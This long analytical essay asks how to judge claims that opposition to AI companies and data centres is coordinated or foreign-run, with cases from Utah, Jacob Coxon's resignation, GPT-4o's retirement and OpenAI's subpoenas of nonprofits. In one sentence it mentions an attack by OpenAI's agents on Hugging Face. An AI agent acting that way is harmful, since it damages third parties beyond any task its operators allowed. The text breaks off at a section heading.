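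On social media, calling someone a bot is often just an insult. In *You are a Bot!* (2023), Dennis Assenmacher and colleagues studied such accusations on Twitter from 2007 onwards. They found that people mostly used "bot" to deny that their opponent was human, and they warned researchers not to train bot detectors on these accusations. That fits Elmas's finding that when crowds check whether combative strangers are bots, the strangers are usually people.

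### Why real disagreement can look fake

People tend to overestimate how many others share their views. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's". Those who agreed thought more than 60 per cent of other students would also agree, while those who refused thought only about a third would agree. An investor who assumes most people share his view of data centres will be surprised by a hall full of opponents, and a hidden organiser would explain the turnout.

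People can also misjudge what their opponents believe. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans six questions about their environmental values, then asked them to guess how a typical member of the other party would answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, Democrats averaged 4.1 and Republicans 3.7. Democrats' guesses were much less accurate than Republicans'. Someone who believes that conservatives don't care about the environment may doubt that a crowd of angry rural Utahns is genuine, though nobody seems to have tested this for data centres. Gallup's May 2026 poll found that 63 per cent of Republicans and 75 per cent of Democrats opposed having a data centre built locally.

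Accusers also need to believe that a campaign could work, and people readily believe that campaigns work on others. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this tendency the third-person effect in 1983. In one of his examples, from the Second World War, Japanese planes dropped leaflets on a unit of Black American soldiers with white officers, urging the soldiers not to die in a white man's war. The army withdrew the unit the next day. Davison knew of no evidence that the leaflets had influenced the soldiers, but they had apparently alarmed the officers.

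Later research has repeatedly found that people expect messages to influence others more than themselves. Bryant Paul and colleagues (2000) combined 32 studies and found a correlation of 0.50 between whom people were asked about (themselves or others) and how much influence they expected, which is large for social psychology. A bigger review in 2008 found a correlation of about 0.31. In surveys of about 1,200 people in Britain and the United States, Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi found that the best predictor of how dangerous people thought misinformation was their belief that others were more vulnerable to it than they were. This belief was a stronger predictor when it concerned strangers than when it concerned friends and family.

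Exposure to real bots strengthens people's belief that bots are widespread. Yan and colleagues reported in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* that participants already overestimated how common bots were and thought other people were more easily influenced by bots than they were. Both tendencies grew after participants saw some bots. Participants also became less confident that they could recognise a bot and more supportive of strict regulation. An accurate announcement that a platform has found 200 fake accounts could therefore lead readers to suspect thousands of genuine accounts.

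### Who gains from an accusation

Facebook's treatment of its critics in 2018 is a well-documented precedent. That January, the financier George Soros said in Davos that the big internet platforms were a menace to society. A coalition called Freedom from Facebook then began campaigning for regulators to break up the company. In November the New York Times reported that Definers Public Affairs, a Washington firm hired by Facebook, had given reporters a document casting Soros as the unacknowledged force behind the coalition. Soros is a frequent target of antisemitic conspiracy theories, so the tactic caused particular outrage, and Facebook dropped the firm the next day.

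Elliot Schrage, Facebook's departing head of communications, took responsibility in a memo. He wrote that the company had wanted to know who was behind the "so-called grassroots coalition", and that Definers had learned that Soros was funding several of its members. By the test in the previous section, that shows only that money reached the groups. Soros's foundation said it had given nothing for a campaign against Facebook. Reporters identified the coalition's main backer as David Magerman, a former hedge-fund executive who had contributed more than $400,000. Facebook was right that a rich donor backed the coalition, but its contractor publicised the wrong one. Definers also shared staff and offices with NTK Network, a news site that ran articles attacking Facebook's competitors.

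Accusing critics of being coordinated helps a company because reporters who are investigating the critics' funding have less time to cover their criticism. An investor in a blocked project also has to explain the failure to his partners, and blaming a foreign influence campaign is less embarrassing than admitting he misjudged the neighbours.

Firms that sell detection of coordinated influence have a financial incentive to find it, since clients are unlikely to keep paying for a service that finds nothing. New Knowledge, an American company that tracked disinformation, is an extreme case. In December 2018 the New York Times reported that the company's chief executive, Jonathon Morgan, had taken part in a secret project during Alabama's 2017 Senate race. An internal report on the project described a "false flag" operation to make it look as if Russian bots were supporting the Republican candidate,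 Roy Moore. Morgan said he had been trying to understand how such operations work.

Campaigners also gain from accusations, because discovering industry money attracts press coverage and donations. The newsletter Obsolete, whose author has a book on AI coming out, describes several discoveries about Build American AI, the nonprofit that paid influencers. Tyler Johnston, who runs the industry watchdog the Midas Project, caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack critics of the industry. Build American AI's sister organisation, Leading the Future, replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship.

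Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. One mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer", pretended to be one of them and posted violent messages, including a picture of an assault rifle. If the connection is right, an industry group was making its critics look dangerous. The campaigners who made the connection had an obvious motive to look for it, but that doesn't make it less serious.

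### The accusations about China

Kevin O'Leary made the most specific claims. He described an "immediate spike in misinformation" after officials approved his Utah project in early May, which is also when residents would have started complaining. He said his team then found "two cells inside of Utah". *From the Trump administration to Kevin O'Leary, there's a new narrative* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his claim that tens of thousands of comments on Instagram and X came from the same batch of internet addresses. He also said that tax filings linked the Alliance for a Better Utah to Neville Roy Singham's network. Asked whether he was suggesting that the groups took Chinese money to attack his project, he replied, "I'm not suggesting it, it's an irrefutable fact."

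O'Leary published no IP addresses. He also needed to explain how his team had obtained them, since Instagram and X don't show users the IP addresses of commenters. Halper and WNYC found that the tax filings didn't show the money he had alleged. Some of the people he named no longer worked for the organisations he accused. One of those organisations was Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that helps Democratic candidates and had posted about the data centre. Gabi Finlayson, a senior partner there, said that nobody paid it to make content, "let alone any foreign government". O'Leary's claims were at least precise enough for reporters to check, and he eventually admitted that he had no evidence.

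Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's claims were harder to check. He called the opposition "not organic and local" and said on Fox Business that "any place" trying to build data centres was "getting bombarded with foreign-directed propaganda". Rogelberg reports that he offered no concrete evidence. He named no accounts or funders, and a claim about every proposed site in the country would need a great deal of evidence.

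Gavin Baker, a fund manager, gave the most cautious version as a guest on All-In, a podcast hosted by wealthy technology investors. He said it was "starting to feel or seem like" there might be a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party, which is an impression that nobody can check. David Sacks, one of All-In's regular hosts, was also among the White House advisers the House committee asked for a briefing on Chinese influence in the debate. The committee was thus seeking an assessment partly from someone whose own programme had helped to spread the theory.

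Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman who served on the House Intelligence Committee, exaggerated the scale of a bot campaign even though doing so went against his apparent interests. After X announced in August that 200 accounts in a bot farm of 200,000 had been working against data centres, he told Deseret News, "It's not just 200; it's probably 200,000." He may have meant that the whole farm was involved, which X's figures contradict, or that X had missed most of the accounts involved, for which he offered no evidence. Stewart founded Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, so he had no obvious reason to discredit critics of the industry. In the same interview, he warned against telling a community that it had "all been duped by China", because some of its concerns were real. His years on the intelligence committee may have made Chinese operations seem likelier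 to him than to most people, but he mentioned nothing he had learned there.

Flavio Hickel, a political scientist at Washington College, told Rogelberg that China was a "comfortable boogeyman" for a president whose supporters disagreed about AI. That would explain why the theory appealed to the administration, but it isn't evidence that the theory was false. Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, argued that if China could change American opinion that much, it would have done so on more important subjects. This is a good objection to the claim that China created the backlash, but a weak one to the smaller claim that a Chinese contractor posted about electricity prices, since that would take only some accounts and a few employees.

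### The same habit among critics

Critics of data centres have their own stock explanation for accusations of outside influence. Tim Donaghy, research director of Greenpeace USA, told Axios that corporations trying to dodge legitimate criticism always blame "outside agitators". He said this in early June, before OpenAI published its evidence of a Chinese operation, so he was answering trade groups that had little evidence. But the same argument could be made against a true accusation. A critic who dismisses every report of foreign accounts as an industry invention is also inferring a hidden purpose from an opponent's interests. Samuel Woolley's complaint about the "vested interest" behind such reports came close to this.

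Political allegiance can also change how people treat the same kind of investigation. Writing days after X's announcement, which many of the Trump administration's supporters welcomed, DiResta pointed out that administration officials had attacked research on foreign influence as censorship and closed the State Department centre that worked on it. She is a party to this argument, because she helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that a State Department official had just accused of acting as a proxy for government censors. Still, anyone who thought that work illegitimate in 2020 needs a better reason for accepting X's much thinner evidence in 2026 than the fact that it concerned China.

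Obsolete goes further than its evidence when it argues that OpenAI's leaders want to kill regulation by any means necessary and are putting layers between the company and "dirty tricks". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did give Leading the Future $25 million, and the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped set up the group. In a text message, the director of Build American AI referred to OpenAI as a funder. OpenAI denies funding the group and says that Brockman gave in a personal capacity and that it has no visibility into Leading the Future's operations.

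These are strong reasons to think that OpenAI's executives share the group's aims, but they don't show that anyone at OpenAI ordered or knew about the fake accounts. The newsletter also quotes a former OpenAI lawyer who wrote that Lehane could shut the group down, and adds that nobody corrected him. People leave many posts on X uncorrected, so the lack of a correction is very weak evidence.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

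In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. The post had more than 100 million views within a day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action.

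*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes how quickly others called the post a campaign. Parker Thayer, a researcher who investigates nonprofit funding, called it "the start of a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with Anthropic, replied that the groundwork for "this psy op" had been prepared for a long time.

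Thayer offered more evidence than Musk did. He found that people who warn of extinction from AI had shared the post in its first few minutes. He said many of them belonged to the same funding networks as the AI companies, since Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn give money to AI safety groups and have also invested in Anthropic. He also thought it suspicious that Coxon spoke out so close to the release of what he called the most radical AI bill ever introduced.

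The first two clues are about as likely without coordination as with it. People who fear extinction from AI are the most likely to follow a researcher who shares that fear, so they would probably see his post first whether or not anyone had organised them. Moskovitz and Tallinn have funded much of the work on AI safety, so almost any group of people from that field will include some of their grantees. The two clues also overlap, because both show only that the early sharers worked in AI safety. The date of the bill would be stronger evidence if Thayer had shown that its sponsors had been in contact with Coxon beforehand, or that such bills were rare enough for the coincidence to be surprising.

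The theory also has trouble explaining motive. Moskovitz and Tallinn own shares in Anthropic, so they would lose a fortune if AI were regulated "into oblivion", as Thayer put it. Other sceptics believe that the large companies want regulation because smaller competitors would find it too expensive. That is at least consistent, but Anthropic or its investors would have to have welcomed a post that called the company irresponsible while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon also gave up his equity to leave, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. That makes it less likely that he was acting for money, though it isn't evidence about whether others planned to promote his post.

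Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, thinks they did. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) traces Coxon's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in politics and technology, which had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 he reportedly got a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation, a figure that Goertzel himself calls gossip. Goertzel also cites the movement's career advice, which encourages people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

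If all of this is right, Coxon was worried about AI before he worked on it. That corrects any story of a programmer suddenly horrified by his own work, but it doesn't make his opinion less organic. A scholarship four years earlier is poor evidence that anyone paid him to resign or told him when to. Goertzel concedes that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. He supports the claim that Coxon timed his exit for maximum effect only with his view that the timing was probably no coincidence.

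Obsolete replied that no astroturf campaign could get 100 million views in a day, and that if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. This is a persuasive answer to the accusation that fake accounts produced the whole response. But a few dozen friends could have agreed to share a post that millions of strangers then spread by themselves, and the total number of views wouldn't reveal their agreement.

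*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) gives a better reason to doubt the theory. Researchers had been quitting AI companies over safety for years, and their warnings mostly stayed within the AI world. Lambert thinks this one spread because the public had become more worried after events such as an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The funders and the network of sympathetic accounts existed during the earlier resignations too, so they can't easily explain why this one was different. Lambert's explanation is also a guess made after the event, and he can't know that Coxon was "totally unaware" of what would follow.

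Musk owns X, so he was unusually well placed to settle the question. The platform's records would show how the first few hundred accounts came across the post and whether any of them shared devices, but he didn't publish any such evidence.

### When the suspicious party is right

An accuser with a motive can still be correct. In early June the pro-AI groups told Axios that China was behind many posts against data centres, a claim their industry stood to gain from. Days later OpenAI reported that it had found a Chinese operation doing this.

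The groups were right that a Chinese campaign existed, but their evidence didn't show it. Their examples included an account in South Asia that criticised billionaires, one in Africa that repeated a New York Times story about a data centre in Georgia, and one in Poland that quoted a prediction by the head of the investment firm BlackRock. None of these came from China, and two repeated claims from real sources. OpenAI found the operation through the users' prompts and work reports, which the groups couldn't see.

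An accuser's interests should therefore affect how much weight to give an unsupported accusation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer would blame a covert campaign 80 per cent of the time if there were one and 70 per cent of the time if there weren't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so his accusation raises the probability of a campaign from 5 per cent to only about 6 per cent. An investigator who makes such an accusation in 50 per cent of cases with a campaign and 1 per cent of cases without one has a ratio of 50, which raises the same 5 per cent to 72 per cent. The developer's accusation is very weak evidence of a campaign because he would probably have made it anyway, but it isn't evidence against one.

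An investigator's motive matters much less if they publish evidence that others can check. A list of accounts that share a phone number means the same thing whoever compiled it, although readers should still ask whether the compiler left out accounts on their own side. Findings that go against an investigator's interests, such as OpenAI's conclusion that the Chinese posts had hardly reached anyone, also deserve extra weight.

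### Checks that limit bias

Telling people to be fair doesn't seem to make them much fairer. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies about it, one supporting each side. Students normally find more faults in the study that contradicts their view, and instructions to be as objective as possible didn't change this. Students were less biased when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

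Investigators can use the same question. Thayer's three clues also fit the industry's side. Leading the Future's donors include people with stakes in several AI companies, its allies presumably share one another's posts quickly, and its spending coincides with elections. If those clues aren't enough to call every pro-industry post part of a covert operation, they aren't enough to call Coxon's post part of one. Critics of the industry can apply the test to themselves by asking whether they would accept a billionaire's donation as proof that he controlled a group they admired.

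A test for coordination is more reliable if the investigator doesn't know which side an account is on. One analyst can remove the names and messages and pass on only the posting times, creation dates and shared links, and a second can decide which accounts look coordinated. The second analyst should receive similar numbers of accounts from both sides. Hiding the messages isn't possible when they are the evidence, but a colleague with the opposite view can judge some of them independently and compare answers with the investigator.

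Naming in advance what would disprove an accusation also helps, because people are good at explaining away unexpected results. Before opening the tax filings, O'Leary's team could have committed in writing to dropping the claim about Chinese millions if the group's revenue hadn't risen. Thayer could have said that early sharing by people who fear AI would not count as evidence if the same people had shared earlier resignations just as quickly. A critic who thinks the industry invented the Chinese accounts could say what evidence would change her mind, such as confirmation by researchers outside the industry. Linvill's search at Clemson has since provided some confirmation of that kind.

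More elaborate procedures have a mixed record. American intelligence agencies teach analysts to write out every plausible explanation and look for evidence against each one, a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a task with a known answer. The analysts who used it skipped some steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that it reduced bias and signs that it could make judgements less consistent.

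The most useful check may be to give the evidence to someone who would be happy if the accusation failed. If X had given Linvill the names of all 200 accounts, he could have looked up each one instead of searching for a single hashtag.

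## How AI companies act on suspected campaigns

Companies rarely have time for blind comparisons or outside checks before they must respond to a surge of criticism. They may dismiss genuine criticism as a campaign, or give in to criticism that a covert campaign has manufactured.

### Two ways to be wrong

| Mistake | What the company loses | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing genuine criticism | Early warning of a fault, and the goodwill of people who reported it | Users or residents who are left with the problem, and critics whom the company accuses |
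| Yielding to a manufactured wave | A decision it may have had good reasons for | Users who liked the decision and whom nobody asked |

Yielding can also encourage whoever ran the campaign to try again.

These costs determine how sure a company should be before it dismisses a wave of complaints. Let p be the probability that a covert campaign manufactured the wave, D the cost of dismissing it if it is genuine, and Y the cost of yielding if it is fake. Dismissing is the cheaper bet only if:

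p > D ÷ (D + Y)

Suppose ignoring a real problem would cost a company $8 million in lost customers, and reversing a good decision would cost $2 million. The company should then dismiss the complaints only if it is more than 80 per cent sure they are fake. In the earlier example, a rare error shared by several posts raised the probability of a campaign from 5 to 72 per cent, which is still too low to justify dismissing them.

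A company that counts only its own losses will dismiss complaints too readily. If ignoring the problem would also cost residents $12 million, D rises to $20 million and the threshold to 91 per cent. The formula also covers only two choices, ignoring the complaints or giving in. The company can usually investigate first, which costs much less than either mistake.

### Criticism as an argument and as a count

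A fake account can post something accurate, so a company should judge an argument on its merits. A utility's price filings can help show whether a data centre will raise its neighbours' electricity bills, and a software company can test a reported bug without knowing who reported it. Testimony, however, depends on the witness. A nurse's post about what a chatbot told her patient is much weaker evidence if the nurse doesn't exist, though the company can still search its records for similar cases.

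Companies also use criticism as a rough measure of how many people are unhappy, and fake accounts distort that measure. If a company receives 10,000 complaints about a change and 45 per cent are fake, an executive who dismisses them all for that reason ignores 5,500 real complaints and 4,500 fake ones.

The company also has to estimate the 45 per cent, usually with a detector that makes mistakes. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, which here becomes:

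true share of fakes = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (share of fakes caught − false positive rate)

The table applies it to three invented detectors that each flag 45 per cent of the 10,000 complaints:

| Fakes caught | Real complaints wrongly flagged | True share of fakes | Real complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 44% | About 5,600 |
| 80% | 30% | 30% | 7,000 |
| 60% | 40% | 25% | 7,500 |

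La Gatta and colleagues tested ten detector versions on their mock social network, and all ten did worse than the one in the last row. If a detector flags real and fake complaints at the same rate, the formula divides by zero and the company can't estimate what share of complaints is fake.

Even an exact count of real complaints wouldn't show how many users are unhappy, because it includes only people who care enough to write. The company could receive the same 5,500 complaints whether 100,000 users disliked the change or a million did. A random survey would let it estimate the number. If the company has 10 million users and 120 out of 1,000 surveyed dislike the change, it can estimate that between 10 and 14 per cent of all users do, which is at least a million people. If only ten dislike it, the estimate is about 1 per cent, or 100,000 people.

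A survey misses people who have already left, and it doesn't distinguish mild annoyance from serious harm unless it includes a question about how much the change matters. Reading the complaints can fill some of these gaps, because people often explain what went wrong.

### Cracker Barrel's logo

The American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel is one of the best-known recent cases of yielding. In August 2025 it replaced its old logo, a man sitting beside a barrel, with plain lettering, then brought the old logo back about a week later, after Donald Trump urged it to. The company had reasons for a wider redesign. Fortune (2025) reported that customer traffic was down 16 per cent on 2019, and that the company's research found consumers rated it below competitors on food quality, value and convenience.

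PeakMetrics, a social analytics company, examined posts about the logo on X in the 24 hours after the story broke. According to PR Daily, it classed 44.5 per cent of them as coming from bots or possible bots, rising to 49 per cent among posts calling for a boycott. PR Daily summarised this as about half of the outcry being fake, although the figures include possible bots. The signs of automation included duplicate messages, repeated reposting and posting almost round the clock. Angry people also copy and repost each other, so the true share of posts from bots could be well below 44.5 per cent.

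That September, Cracker Barrel told investors that traffic had fallen by about 8 per cent since the new logo appeared, so real customers were probably staying away. But some of them may have heard about the logo only because fake posts helped make it national news and real accounts, including those of Trump and Senator Marsha Blackburn, then joined in.

It is therefore unclear whether the reversal was a mistake. A quick survey could have shown whether diners' opinions differed from those of people on X, and whether diners minded the new logo or had older complaints about the food, which bringing back the old logo couldn't fix.

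### GPT-4o

OpenAI faced a similar choice that month. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which users had been talking to for over a year, from the ChatGPT menu. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

A program that looks for coordinated accounts might well have flagged the protest. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 of the movement's posts by theme, and 10.9 per cent were about collective action. The movement was still organic, because the protesters organised openly and held the opinion themselves.

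About 8,500 posts described users' experiences with GPT-4o, and about 8,800 dealt with OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Another theme was notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether the replacement was ready. OpenAI could act on complaints like these without bringing the model back.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts more closely. Only 41 per cent fitted any of the ten themes it coded for, so most added to the volume without giving a reason of those kinds. About 13 per cent showed practical dependence on the model, for example at work, and about 27 per cent showed emotional attachment. Some users objected on principle to losing the choice, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

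After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI could measure demand by how many people used it. When the company announced the model's retirement in January 2026, it reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand among people who could choose the model, because it also counts free users, who couldn't. If one user in 20 was paying, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of subscribers. The figure also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to the people still using it.

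OpenAI gave no notice in August and about two weeks' notice the second time, which was short for anyone who had built their work around the model. Of the responses compared here, OpenAI's did the most to help the company learn from its critics. OpenAI treated the protest as genuine, made a concession it could later undo, and had better evidence when it decided again.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI treated a different group of critics as possible agents of a rival. One evening in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from the company to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time staff. Encode had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit business and supported SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that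 OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode and Calvin.

OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, was suing to stop the restructuring. In February 2025 he had led a $97.4 billion bid for the company, and Fortune (2025), citing a court filing, reported that he had asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to help finance it. NDTV reported that, according to OpenAI, Zuckerberg did not join. Musk was therefore trying to recruit others against OpenAI, but that doesn't show that he had recruited these nonprofits.

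At least seven nonprofits disclosed receiving subpoenas, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. They were Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the Midas Project and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI).

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter post critical of the company, reproduced all nine requests to Calvin. Some fitted OpenAI's stated purpose much better than others:

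| What OpenAI asked Calvin for | Would it help to find a link to a rival? |
|---|---|
| Musk's part in founding Encode, and any gifts from him | Yes |
| Messages or coordination with Musk, Meta or Zuckerberg about OpenAI | Yes |
| Musk's part in an open letter to OpenAI, and documents about the 2025 bid | Yes |
| All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | Yes, but it covers every other donor too |
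| All documents about OpenAI's governance or structure | Very little |
| All documents about SB 53 or its effect on OpenAI | Very little |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas on X. He wrote that Encode had been among the first outside groups to file a brief supporting Musk, that it had not fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. He called subpoenas a routine step and said that requests for "all" documents are standard language, which lawyers on both sides then narrow. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. According to The Decoder, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them".

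Her question was fair, and OpenAI's own hidden funding of a child-safety coalition shows why people ask it. But the evidence for suspecting these groups was weak. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, wrote that most people in AI safety were sceptical of the restructuring, so a safety group would probably have taken the same side as Musk without any contact with him. One clue in the dispute was a company called Tesla Place, LLC, which shares a name with Musk's car company, but the homeowners said it was named after an old street.

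Calvin denied any link, writing that Musk did not fund Encode and that nobody there had ever spoken to Musk. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, joked that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". At least one of the seven did have an old tie to Musk, who gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Under the test for tracing money, this shows only that he was once a donor, ten years before the dispute.

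Michael Page, a former litigator who used to work at OpenAI, checked Kwon's explanation against the groups he knew had received subpoenas. Only Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case, and the brief included information on Encode's funding. All of the groups had campaigned against the restructuring and publicly criticised Musk. Page had worked with several of them on an open letter, so he was not neutral, but anyone can check the court filings.

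The subpoenas burdened small organisations. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston reported that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of its subpoena. Landymore reports that Johnston told an interviewer it was "a bit scary" that such a valuable company had his address. To answer his subpoena in full, Johnston would have had to list every journalist, congressional office and former OpenAI employee with whom his group had discussed the restructuring.

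That request also made it harder for OpenAI to learn from its critics. Neel Nanda, a researcher at the rival lab Google DeepMind, pointed out that SB 53 was a whistleblower bill and that some of the messages about it involved former OpenAI employees. Employees who noticed a safety problem would have had a new reason not to tell an outside group. A letter asking each organisation about Musk would have taken little effort and avoided this effect, though a group with something to hide could have lied in reply.

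Some people at OpenAI objected, including Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great", although he thought that saying so might put his career at risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also quotes his view that Musk was "certainly out to get us". Achiam contrasted the episode with a 2024 scandal over agreements that stopped former employees from criticising OpenAI, which the company corrected once the agreements became public. This time Kwon defended the company's actions. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, which could explain the original requests but not why Kwon defended them.

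OpenAI had also taken a narrower step against CANI, which supported a bill that could have hindered the restructuring. Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) describes the company's complaint to California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying rules. With such a complaint, an independent body decides what a group must disclose, and the company doesn't get to read the group's correspondence.

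### What the courts established

The litigation didn't confirm OpenAI's suspicions about the nonprofits. In late August 2025 a magistrate judge postponed further discovery (the stage at which each side can demand documents) into Musk's bid and any part Meta had played, as Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. Calvin wrote that his lawyers had objected to the subpoena and never got a reply. Kwon said that the exchanges were civil, but that Calvin's lawyers denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests. Discovery had closed by that October, and Kwon said most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

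OpenAI then focused on Musk himself. In April 2026 Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The next month a jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026).

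OpenAI won the case without anyone having to decide whether Musk had organised its critics. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by hiring away its employees to build a rival. On a web page, OpenAI now accuses Musk of leading a smear campaign and coordinating with Zuckerberg, but it does not name any of the seven nonprofits there.

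The subpoenas also did not stop the criticism. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company were tied together "at the ankles", because their boards largely overlap. OpenAI could respond to her criticism or change the boards without knowing anything about the San Francisco Foundation's donors.

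### The smaller project in Utah

Kevin O'Leary conceded much more to his critics while still questioning their motives. A month after the county approved the Stratos data centre, he agreed to cut 20,000 of its 40,000 acres (Harris 2026, *Kevin O’Leary says he’ll shrink the Box Elder data center*). Stuart Adams, the president of Utah's Senate, had demanded a 75 per cent cut (Wehner 2026, *Kevin O'Leary says Utah AI data center project will shrink*). O'Leary still blamed misinformation for the opposition (Thurgood 2026, *Kevin O'Leary agrees to cut the Stratos data center's size in half*). By August he had reduced the planned power from 9 gigawatts to one (Dina 2026, *Kevin O’Leary admits he ‘screwed up’ his giant Utah data centre plan*).

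His concessions are hard to reconcile with his claim that China was behind the opposition. If he believed foreign accounts had manufactured it, halving the project would have meant giving in to them. Adams and other state leaders, who had also faced a backlash over the project, evidently thought the angry people were voters.

East Idaho News' *Kevin O’Leary admits he ‘screwed up’ initial rollout of Box Elder County* (2026) reports that he admitted he should have addressed environmental concerns from the beginning. In August, however, he still described the mistake as one of messaging, although the project's size had been one of the main complaints. He could have heard those concerns from the people who protested in early May, before he accused two local organisations and faced a defamation suit.

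### An open statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to go public, a group of prominent people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

The statement was an openly organised campaign. The Center for AI Safety announced its part in a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), and the signatories gave the share sale as the reason for the timing. Someone looking for a hidden sponsor could still suspect several of the signatories. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Musk's AI company, xAI, and Bill McKibben co-founded 350.org, one of the environmental groups in the report on foreign money.

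The signatories also disagree with one another about AI. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they include Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos and wants AI development to go faster. Another is Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to stop the race to superintelligence. One secret sponsor is unlikely to have directed both.

This range of opinion shows that the criticism comes from more than one faction, but it makes the statement a poor guide to what Anthropic should change. People who think AI regulation is too strict and people who think it is too weak can both object to "self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, but the count doesn't measure public opinion, since only people who agreed had a reason to sign.

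Some of the accusations are easy to check. For example, the organisers cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally, and anyone can compare the company's policies from before and after. Whether the change was reckless is harder to judge and depends partly on whether a pause by one company would have made the others slow down.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a reply. It has avoided OpenAI's mistake by not publicly accusing the signatories of working for a rival. Its staff can still read and discuss the criticism, and in September its head of alignment science openly agreed with much of Jacob Coxon's criticism. But without a reply, outsiders can't tell whether the company has considered the accusations. It could list the pledges it has changed and give its reason for each, and the signatories could then say which reasons they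 reject.

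## Effects on lawmakers, regulators and public debate

OpenAI needed a lawsuit to demand its critics' records, but Congress can subpoena such records directly, and federal agencies can investigate a group's taxes or prosecute its leaders. These officials also have to find out what the public wants, and they can misjudge it by treating real voters as foreign agents or by counting fake voters as real.

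### Letters to the FBI and the tax authority

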